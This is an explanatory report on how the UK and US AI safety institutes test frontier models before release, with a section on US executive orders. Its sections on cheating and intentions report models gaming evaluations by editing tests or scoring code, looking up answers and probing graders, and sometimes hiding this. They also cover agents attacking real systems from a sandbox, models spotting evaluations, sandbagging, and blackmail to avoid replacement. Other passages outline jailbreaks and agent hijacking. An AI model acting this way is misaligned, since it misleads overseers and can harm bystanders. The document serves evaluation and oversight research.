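Outsiders could not always tell whether testers had access this deep. After Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that UK AISI had probably received only the shallowest access, since Anthropic would otherwise have said so. That argument relies on Anthropic's silence, but the post also raised a reasonable broader worry that testers with shallow access may fail to draw out a dangerous ability that users, who have much more time, later discover.

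Deeper access can make test results harder to interpret. OpenAI switched off account bans for UK AISI, which let the testers find failures that a real attacker would have had much more trouble reaching. UK AISI also runs its cyber tests with the developers' cyber filters disabled, so eWeek cautions against applying those results directly to ordinary customers. A score from an unprotected model is closer to a measure of what could happen if the safeguards failed.

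### Tasks and elicitation

The technical report by US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) describes their joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in unusual detail. The testers asked the model questions, set it practical tasks, had experts observe it as it worked, and tried to break its safeguards.

UK AISI chose 47 hacking tasks. Fifteen came from a public competition, so the institute knew how human contestants had fared, but solutions might have been in the model's training data. Experts inside and outside the institute had written the other 32 privately. Those were less likely to be in the training data and could imitate plausible misuse. The institute did not test some skills, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

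In the practical tasks the model works as an agent, and the testers' software runs it in a loop:

1. The software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it has done so far.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes an action, such as a command to run.
3. The software carries out the command on an isolated virtual computer and adds the result to the record.

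The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. In CAISI's hacking tests, the limit was 100 messages, and the tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software.

A model can fail a task because a tool breaks or a prompt is unclear. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Before running the full set of tasks, staff at both institutes ran a separate practice set, read the results and fixed what was getting in the model's way. UK AISI still had to repair its Python tool after the full run, and scores rose when it did. The institutes expected users to find more ways to improve the model's performance after its release.

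UK AISI also tested what the model could do with human help. If the model failed a task alone, a tester might describe the vulnerability to it or redirect it when it got stuck. This reflects how a criminal would use a model better than a fully automatic test does, but it takes skilled staff time and covers few tasks.

Since 2026, testers have also had to put serious work into keeping agents inside the test. In the incident UK AISI disclosed in August, it had given agents internet access to imitate the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used that access against real systems. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming most of its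 work around the start of October.

### Scores and comparisons

An attacker can keep trying until something works, so the institutes reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. This measure can make an unreliable model look strong. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 65% when p is 10%.

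Pass@10 is a suitable measure when an attacker can see at once that an exploit has worked and loses nothing by trying again. It would overstate the danger if a failed attempt set off an alarm, or if the user couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

The number of tasks also limits how precise a score can be. The institutes reported a standard error for each average, calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. With 40 tasks and a success rate of about a third, the standard error is roughly seven percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models is very weak evidence that their abilities differ.

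Testers run the same tasks on earlier models to judge whether a release would increase the danger, since people may already have a model that is just as capable. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnets, which made the institutes less likely to underestimate the new model but may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

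Testers also compare models with human results. The biology questions came with scores from PhD-level experts. CAISI's hacking tests came with the fastest human team's time on each challenge, which ranged from under ten minutes to many hours.

After testing, the testers give the developer their findings. The developer may then repair a flaw, strengthen the safeguards, postpone the launch or release the model unchanged. In a disclaimer attached to the Sonnet report, the institutes told readers not to take the results as showing whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The disclaimer leaves the decision with the company and protects a public body from appearing to endorse a product.

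### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes gave Anthropic their first findings on the upgraded Sonnet before the company released it on 22 October 2024, and they published the results on 19 November. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time they had shared the results of parallel tests on an unreleased model. The tests were "joint" in that each institute ran its own and the two compared methods and findings.

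| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: 29 hacking tasks for technical non-experts | 90% | 82% |
| UK AISI: 14 hacking tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| CAISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| CAISI: improving other AI models | 57% | 48% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

The new model scored within one task of the best earlier model on both hacking tests, so the results conflict less than they seem to. It solved five of 14 apprentice-level tasks, compared with four for its best predecessor, and 13 of CAISI's 40 challenges, compared with 14 for the best earlier model. The evidence therefore showed that the new model was about as good at hacking as models already on sale.

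Human help made little difference on the tasks that UK AISI examined closely. In one, the model had to corrupt the records that direct web traffic, so that victims would be sent to the wrong machine. It found all the devices on the network and drew up a correct plan, but could not carry it out even with a tester guiding it. On a harder task, it found two of three vulnerabilities but got no further, despite hints.

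In biology, CAISI found that the model performed well below human experts on most kinds of question, but beat them on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. Testers would have missed this if they had not given the model tools. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

CAISI got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to answer requests it should refuse. UK AISI also found that it could routinely get past them. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes this as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Anthropic still released the model, and the institutes had no power to object. The release gave little cause for objection at the time, because a model that fails most apprentice tasks is of limited use to a serious attacker even without safeguards.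 The same weakness would have been far more worrying in Mythos Preview, which was solving most of UK AISI's expert challenges 18 months later.

The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in much the same way before its release in December 2024. NIST lists cyber, biology and software development as the subjects of that test, but not safeguards, which the earlier test had covered.

### Finding and repairing flaws in 2025

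The Sonnet exercise tested a model at one point in time. In 2025 the institutes worked with developers over months, looking for specific flaws the companies could fix.

In July, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, for instance to visit websites where the user has an account. The testers used early access from OpenAI to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, these would have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

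The testers first thought an attacker couldn't use the vulnerabilities because of OpenAI's other protections. They then bypassed those protections by adding an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. CAISI reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

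This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the repair as quick and the collaboration as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements, but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Still, the finding is credible, because OpenAI had little reason to invent flaws that exposed its own users. It is good evidence that government testers can catch what a well-funded developer has missed, but weaker evidence for testing before release, because CAISI found the flaws when the product was already in use.

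UK AISI began its work with OpenAI further ahead of launch. From May 2025, its testers searched OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many forbidden requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI had launched both ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, retraining some filters and correcting how it enforced its rules.

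According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks that got past the full system, but they needed sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finding one.

The two institutes also found weaknesses in the filters that guard Anthropic's Claude models, both before and after release. One of these led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards instead of blocking a single attack. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the in-depth access that both companies gave, including tools and safeguard details that aren't public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count dozens of vulnerabilities that UK AISI has found in pre-deployment evaluations.

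All these repairs concerned software or safeguards. A company can fix a flaw in a product in a day and wants to, because the flaw threatens its own customers. It can't remove a model's skill at hacking so easily, and customers may be paying for that skill. When testers report a dangerous ability, the developer has to choose between stronger safeguards, a restricted release and a delay, and the last two cost it sales.

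### Testing Chinese models without an agreement

CAISI skips the first steps of the procedure when it assesses Chinese open-weight models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025 and one of GLM-5.2, by the Beijing company Z.ai, in July 2026. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the models on rented servers, which also kept its test questions off the developers' servers.

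CAISI ran the model itself, which gave it full control but also new ways to make mistakes. A badly configured model performs worse than it should, and its developer could fairly dispute the score. Before relying on its set-up, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results. It also used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers.

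| Test, with score in per cent | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: writing exploits for the Chrome browser's code engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: public software repair tasks | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: private software translation tasks | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

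GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on the public software tasks but trailed it by 36 on the private ones. The contrast shows why governments write their own tests, though it doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 had seen the public tasks in training, because the two tests measure different skills. Z.ai had ranked its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test of its own.

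To compare models that had taken different tests, CAISI used item response theory, a method from human examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the probability that the model solves the task at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then found the values that best fit all the results. On its scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, which let it compare GLM-5.2 with models from 2024 without running every test again.

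Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended on how testers phrased it. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking questions but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a criminal purpose. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But CAISI treats its safeguard results as a minimum estimate of the potential for misuse, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

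Timing is the main weakness of this kind of testing. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published the findings on 17 July. Anyone could have downloaded the model in the month before the warning came out.

CAISI also tests American and Chinese models for different purposes. Its testers help American developers improve their products, while its tests of Chinese models inform potential adopters and officials who want to know how far China has advanced. NIST lists looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems among the centre's current duties. A foreign developer could hardly settle those questions by cooperating, since an agency that suspected a hidden backdoor would not take the developer's word that there was none.

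## What a pre-release test can and cannot show

A government might want a pre-release test to support any of three claims: that a model can do something dangerous, that it can't, or that it is safe to release. Each claim needs different evidence, so testers have to decide which claim they are testing before they choose tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers evaluation objectives and the choice of evaluations right after its introduction. It was the first best-practice guide from the network, which links public institutes from nine countries and the European Union, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

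### Ability, inability and safety

Ability is the easiest of these to establish, because one clear success is enough. Mythos Preview's takeover of UK AISI's simulated company network, for example, left no reasonable doubt that it had the skill. But a success shows ability only under the conditions of the test, which in that case included no security staff, and testers have to make sure the model didn't find a way around the task.

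A model's failure at a task is much harder to interpret than a success. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, stopped too early or tried too few times. The model could also have failed on purpose. Testers can't try every prompt with every tool, so to claim that a model can't do something, they must argue that its results on the tasks they ran extend to tasks they didn't run. In November 2024 UK AISI published a template for making this argument about offensive cyber capability.

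Testers can make a stronger case that a model is incapable of a real attack by setting it easier tasks. If it fails them even with an expert's help, it will probably fail at the attack itself. This reasoning worked for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not for Mythos Preview and its successors, which pass the easier tasks. The case for releasing the strongest models therefore has to rest on something other than inability.

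*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation based on evaluations can work only if the assumptions behind the evaluations are explicit. It starts from the fact that a model's specific abilities emerge in training rather than by design, so the developer doesn't know in advance what the model will be able to do. A developer claiming that its model lacks an ability would have to state, for example, that its testers worked about as hard as an attacker would, and give reasons for believing it.

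A capability test alone cannot show that a model is safe to release. Officials would also need to know how hard the safeguards are to get around, who will have access, whether the developer can detect and ban criminals, and how well the likely victims have protected themselves. A model that would be reckless to release as a free download could be tolerable as a monitored service for vetted companies.

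UK AISI runs its cyber tests with the developers' filters off, so some of the evidence about safety has to come from separate tests of the safeguards. In December 2025 the British government summarised two years of testing in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute's testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tried, although on newer systems this took hours instead of minutes. Hours of expert work may deter a casual user but won't stop a foreign intelligence service, so the same finding could support release or count against it, depending on which attackers the government fears. A bypass of a released model's safeguards also prompted the June 2026 directive that made Anthropic suspend access.

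Even with all these facts, someone has to decide how much risk to accept in return for the model's benefits, and testers have no special authority on that question.

### What ten attempts can miss

Suppose a particular attack succeeds in 2% of a model's attempts. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so testers who stop at ten will usually see no success. An attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

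| True success rate per attempt | Chance that a test of 10 attempts sees no success | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 63% |
| 2% | 82% | 87% |
| 5% | 60% | 99% |
| 10% | 35% | over 99.9% |

If an attack fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If an attack works 2% of the time, testers would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker can often afford that many. UK AISI's successful attacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each, and 100 attempts at that price would cost $4,200.

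Successes in a small test prove that a model can do a task, but they too give only a very rough estimate of how reliably it can do it. Several results that governments have relied on are three successes in ten attempts, including those of the first Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate then runs from about 7% to about 65%. An attacker would need about ten attempts to have an even chance of success at the low end of that range, but would probably succeed on the first attempt at the high end.

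Comparisons between versions are even less reliable. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the first version in three. But if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The better evidence of progress is that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to do.

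These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same. If a model always fails at the same step, a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. A human attacker may do better than calculated by learning from each failure, or may do worse if failures raise an alarm.

Testers run few attempts because long attacks use a lot of computing and staff time. UK AISI's August exercise had 122 runs across seven models and two cyber ranges, an average of fewer than nine for each combination. The institute has since released a tool, optstop, which keeps running tasks whose results are uncertain and stops those whose estimates have settled. This can direct a fixed budget to the tasks that most need more runs, but a handful of runs may still miss a rare success.

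### Weak elicitation and short tests

Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. In 2026 the most important cause was probably the limit testers put on computing. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through an attack gets the same score as one that could not start. Early in the year, UK AISI and the testing firm Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. That summer, UK AISI found that higher limits changed how difficult a task agents could solve and how fast frontier models appeared to improve.

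A low limit can hide how fast models are improving as well as what they can do. If newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones, a small budget narrows the measured gap between them, and officials see slower progress than attackers will. Testers can reduce this problem by reporting scores at several budgets, which shows whether the score was still rising at the largest one.

Keeping tests secure now conflicts with eliciting a model's full capabilities. UK AISI was clearly right to restrict its agents' internet access after the August incident, since a test shouldn't harm bystanders, but an agent with fewer tools may perform worse than one a criminal would build.

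Testers have limited time to address these problems. CAISI had no launch date to meet when it assessed GLM-5.2, and it finished 22 days after the model's release. UK AISI lost early access to American models for 17 days, which would have taken up most of a test that long. Good elicitation comes late, after testers have read the first transcripts and seen why the model failed, so a short test tends to cut the work that matters most for a claim that the model lacks a capability.

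The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that the timing of tests needs planning. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) discusses realistic timelines for different kinds of assessment and early indicators that a capability is emerging. It also lists "deployment reversibility" among the factors that affect when to test. Because a developer can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall released weights, some testing of a hosted model can continue after launch, while testing of an open-weight model must finish before release to be useful to the developer.

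### Models that exploit flaws in the test

Cheating, unlike weak elicitation, can make a model look more able than it is. An automatic grader usually checks only the final answer. If the model found that answer on the internet or got into the grading software, its score goes up even though it never did the task.

CAISI found that models had cheated on its tests after it built an AI tool to search past transcripts. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a late-2025 research post for the centre by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as any solution the evaluator didn't intend, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. This is the right definition for measurement, because a model that misunderstood the rules still hasn't shown the skill, and a model that solves a task as intended will score unfairly low beside one that doesn't.

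NIST lists similar findings from others:

- METR saw models change the tests or the scoring code to get a higher score in software and AI research tasks.
- Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught them looking up benchmark answers online. Performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks.
- Agents repairing software in SWE-bench Verified searched the project's version history for information about later changes.
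- Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, on which any success had to be cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases.

UK AISI looked for the same behaviour in its cyber tests, but its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines it more narrowly, as actions outside the scope of the task or against its rules. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions in full. All five models sometimes tried to cheat, by searching for solutions online, attacking machines that weren't the target, or probing the testing software for the answer. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. At that rate, ten independent runs have a 78% chance of including at least one attempt.

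One test was impossible to complete because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to complete it and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage but accepts that the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. The run produced no useful score, but it may have been better evidence of what the model could do to a real network than the task itself.

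Asking the model is an unreliable way to check for cheating. The models often did not mention that they had cheated, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little more reliable, because they often cheated without discussing it there, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. They generally did on the impossible benchmarks, but UK AISI saw no clear trend and thinks that how a company trains its model matters a good deal. Five models from two companies are too few to settle the question. Even if more capable models cheat no more than others, they may be better at hiding it.

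UK AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated a published score. That claim is credible for now, but it depends on the reviewers catching the cheating. CAISI advises evaluators to close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules clearly in the prompt. It also advises using AI to read the transcripts, because NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour, and wants evaluators to publish how they reviewed them. These steps take time that evaluators may not have before a release. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and UK AISI worries that faster release cycles will leave outside testers unable to verify their results.

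### Why tests of intentions are weaker than tests of hacking

Some tests are meant to find out what a model tends to do when it has a choice, for example whether it deceives users or resists being replaced. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* calls these tendencies "propensities" and treats checking them before release as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring models in use and investigating incidents.

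A model that recognises that its behaviour is being tested can behave well until the test ends. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Good behaviour from such a model is weak evidence of how it will act when it thinks the situation is real.

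Whether a model suspects it is being tested matters much less when it succeeds at a hacking test. A model can't pretend to take over a network, so success proves the ability if testers have ruled out cheating. Failure is weaker evidence that a model can't hack, because the model could have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In late 2025 UK AISI ran an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

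Making the test more realistic helps only to a limited extent. In April 2026, UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model under test may find similar clues and recognize that it is being tested.

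Tests of intentions are also hard to interpret because people can dispute what even bad behaviour shows. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers the argument over an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, says the team closed off the model's other options until the harmful one was the best way to reach its goal. He defends the study by arguing that the model could always have recognised the harm and accepted replacement. Critics can answer that a scenario built to produce blackmail reveals little about how often it would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger agrees that the study was a stress test and doesn't represent normal usage, and says the team stated this prominently.

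Whether a model captured a flag is not disputed in the way its intentions are, because testers can check the simulated network for the result but have no comparable fact to check for an intention. Both kinds of test suffer from small samples, short testing periods and cheating.

### Saturated tasks and changed models

Saturation is a bigger problem in cyber tests, where Mythos Preview solved all of UK AISI's longest tasks. A saturated test can still prove that a model is capable, but it can no longer help officials tell whether the next model is more dangerous than the last, and release decisions often depend on that comparison.

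The remedy is to build harder tasks, as UK AISI did with its newer cyber ranges. This takes expert labour, since someone has to design a network, plant an attack route through it and check that no easier one exists. If models keep improving at the pace of early 2026, a new range may stay difficult enough to be useful for only months.

A result can also go out of date because the model changes. Testers often receive an early version, as UK AISI did when it tested a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the developer may continue training it afterwards. A newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed the first within about a month, under the same product name. Unless the developer tells testers exactly which version it released and what it changed, a government's report may be accurate only for a version that nobody is using.

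Users who have a model's weights can change it too. In October 2026 UK AISI assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effects didn't necessarily last after fine-tuning, in which someone trains the model further on their own data. Testing only the published model would have missed this.

Pre-release test results can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because attackers improve. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Any safeguard that had passed an earlier manual test then had to be retested.

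### Testing earlier and again after release

UK AISI already tests models before and after deployment, according to the British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Repeated tests cover changed models and new jailbreaks, and they give testers time to improve their elicitation. A new version, a much larger computing budget or a new method of attack would each be a good reason to retest.

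Testing a model after release, or even shortly before it, is too late for risks that begin in training. The model that broke into Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had not released. In October 2026, UK AISI wrote that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes gaps that appear during training and evaluation cycles. The institute's guidance sets out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent, which it hopes to develop with companies until they can inform formal standards.

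OpenAI had reached a similar view two weeks earlier, after its own incidents. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a suitable way to argue that a model is safe, because it must combine test results with facts about safeguards and working practices. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as one for an aircraft.

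Outsiders would need access inside the company to check such an argument. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risks also depend on how developers use their models internally. It recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. The assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising serious problems.

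In September 2026 the heads of frontier companies committed to hosting evaluators along these lines. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from the work, but its design has an advantage over an open-ended test because a written claim such as "this model cannot do X" gives outsiders something definite to disprove. Apollo also warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

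## Executive orders and the voluntary 30-day review

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the officials who work for him. He can use one to make the Commerce Department draft a rule or the NSA build a test, but not to command a private company unless the Constitution or a statute already gives him that power. In the best-known case, President Truman ordered the seizure of steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that no law allowed it.

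Orders are also easy to undo, because a new president can cancel them on the first day in office without a vote in Congress. Biden's main order on AI lasted less than 15 months.

### Order 14110 and compulsory reports

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one section applied to companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president require businesses to supply information for national defence. Companies that were training very large models, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected model weights, and the results of their safety tests.

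The duty depended on how much computation a company used. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. A common approximation for a language model's training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of the threshold. With three times as much data, the same model would just have crossed it.

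The order gave the government information but no power to block a release, so a company could report alarming test results and release the model the next day. Critics still objected that Congress had written the act to secure military supplies, not to monitor software. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The duty to report ended with the order, because the act allows a president to require information but does not itself require any.

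### What Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models names no statute that would let officials compel a developer, and its wording also makes participation optional. Agencies "shall" build the scheme, which developers "would be able to" use.

| Provision | What officials have to do | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, section 3(a) | Build a classified test of cyber capability and set a threshold | Receive the assessment, if officials think it appropriate |
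| Designation, 3(a) and 3(b)(i) | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Ask about a model that is still in development |
| Early access, 3(b)(ii) | Protect the developer's secrets | Give the government access for up to 30 days |
| Trusted partners, 3(b)(iii) | Help to choose them | Help to choose them |
| Clearinghouse, 2(d) | Coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair | Take part voluntarily |
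| No preclearance, 3(c) | Not read section 3 as authority for compulsory licensing | Release a model without approval |

The NSA director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order itself contains no score, task or other definition. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST, which officials only have to consult.

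The review is meant for unreleased models, which the NSA can't run without the developer's help. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that companies can't opt out of the agency's oversight, but this is true only of released models, which the agency can benchmark whenever it likes.

### When the 30 days run

Breaking Defense and many others also described the review as 30 days of access "prior to publication". But the order counts the 30 days back from a developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners". Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before general release, usually to find and fix flaws in their own security. The word "other" implies that the government is the first of these partners. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the same sequence, with a narrow release to partners after the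 government gets access.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners on 7 April 2026 and did not release it to the public. If the order had been in force, the government's 30-day review could have begun on 8 March, 30 days before the partners got access. If the period were counted back from public release instead, it would have had no start date, and large technology companies could have been using the model before the government saw it.

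The order's wording leaves two gaps. "Up to" 30 days is a maximum, so a much shorter period would satisfy the text. The order sets no date for a developer that skips the partner stage and releases its model to everyone at once. Officials later wrote a framework that may address both gaps, but the White House has not published it.

### Partners, flaws and the limits of the order

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners in April, whereas under the order the government and the developer choose partners together to protect critical infrastructure. CISA must also make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access is valuable to companies that sell security products, but the order has no criteria for choosing among them.

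Partners with a strong model will find many flaws, often the same ones. If ten companies scan the same code library, its volunteer maintainers may receive ten reports of a single error, along with false alarms. The order therefore directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scans, verify reported flaws, and decide which repairs are most urgent.

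The Treasury had until 2 July to form the clearinghouse, but the order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for it for the 2027 financial year. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and security flaws could attract attackers. A foreign intelligence service, for example, would want a list of serious unpatched flaws.

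The clause on preclearance says only that nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and the president can still use powers he has under other laws. Section 4 already relies on such laws, as it directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those prosecutions can lead to prison sentences because Congress made hacking and fraud crimes long ago.

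Under the final section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to sue the NSA for taking too long.

### One model's path through the review

Suppose a developer is training a model called Heron, which it plans to release to partners on 1 April 2027 and to the public on 1 June.

1. In January the developer asks the government whether Heron is likely to be covered, and the NSA benchmarks an early version.
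2. In February the NSA director decides that Heron passes the threshold. The developer learns the result, but perhaps not which tasks decided it.
3. On 2 March government access begins. Officials test what Heron can do and may use it to look for flaws in federal systems.
4. During March the developer and officials choose the partners, including a maker of hospital software, two banks and an electricity company.
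5. On 1 April the partners start scanning their systems. They send flaws to the clearinghouse, which checks them and passes them to whoever can write the patch.
6. On 1 June the developer releases Heron to the public.

Officials would have started using Heron 91 days before the public could. Two-thirds of that time comes from the two months of early access the developer chose to give its partners, which the order doesn't require.

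The developer could also have left the process at almost any point. It could have chosen not to ask about Heron, or asked and then refused access. If officials found on 20 March that Heron could break into well-defended networks, section 3 would give them no power to postpone the April release. They could ask the developer to wait, warn the likely victims, or use another law.

### From 90 days to 30

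An earlier draft set a 90-day review period. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. According to Newsday, he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and he did not want to put that lead at risk. He signed the version with the 30-day review 12 days later without a ceremony. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the shorter review period as the AI industry's latest victory against heavier federal oversight.

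The industry wanted a shorter review, but there is also a security argument for one. UK AISI estimated in July that open-weight models reach the cyber capability of the best closed models in about four to seven months. A 90-day review before partners got access would use up between 43% and 75% of that time, and hospitals and software makers could not use the model to find flaws in their own systems until the review ended. A 30-day review would use up 14% to 25%.

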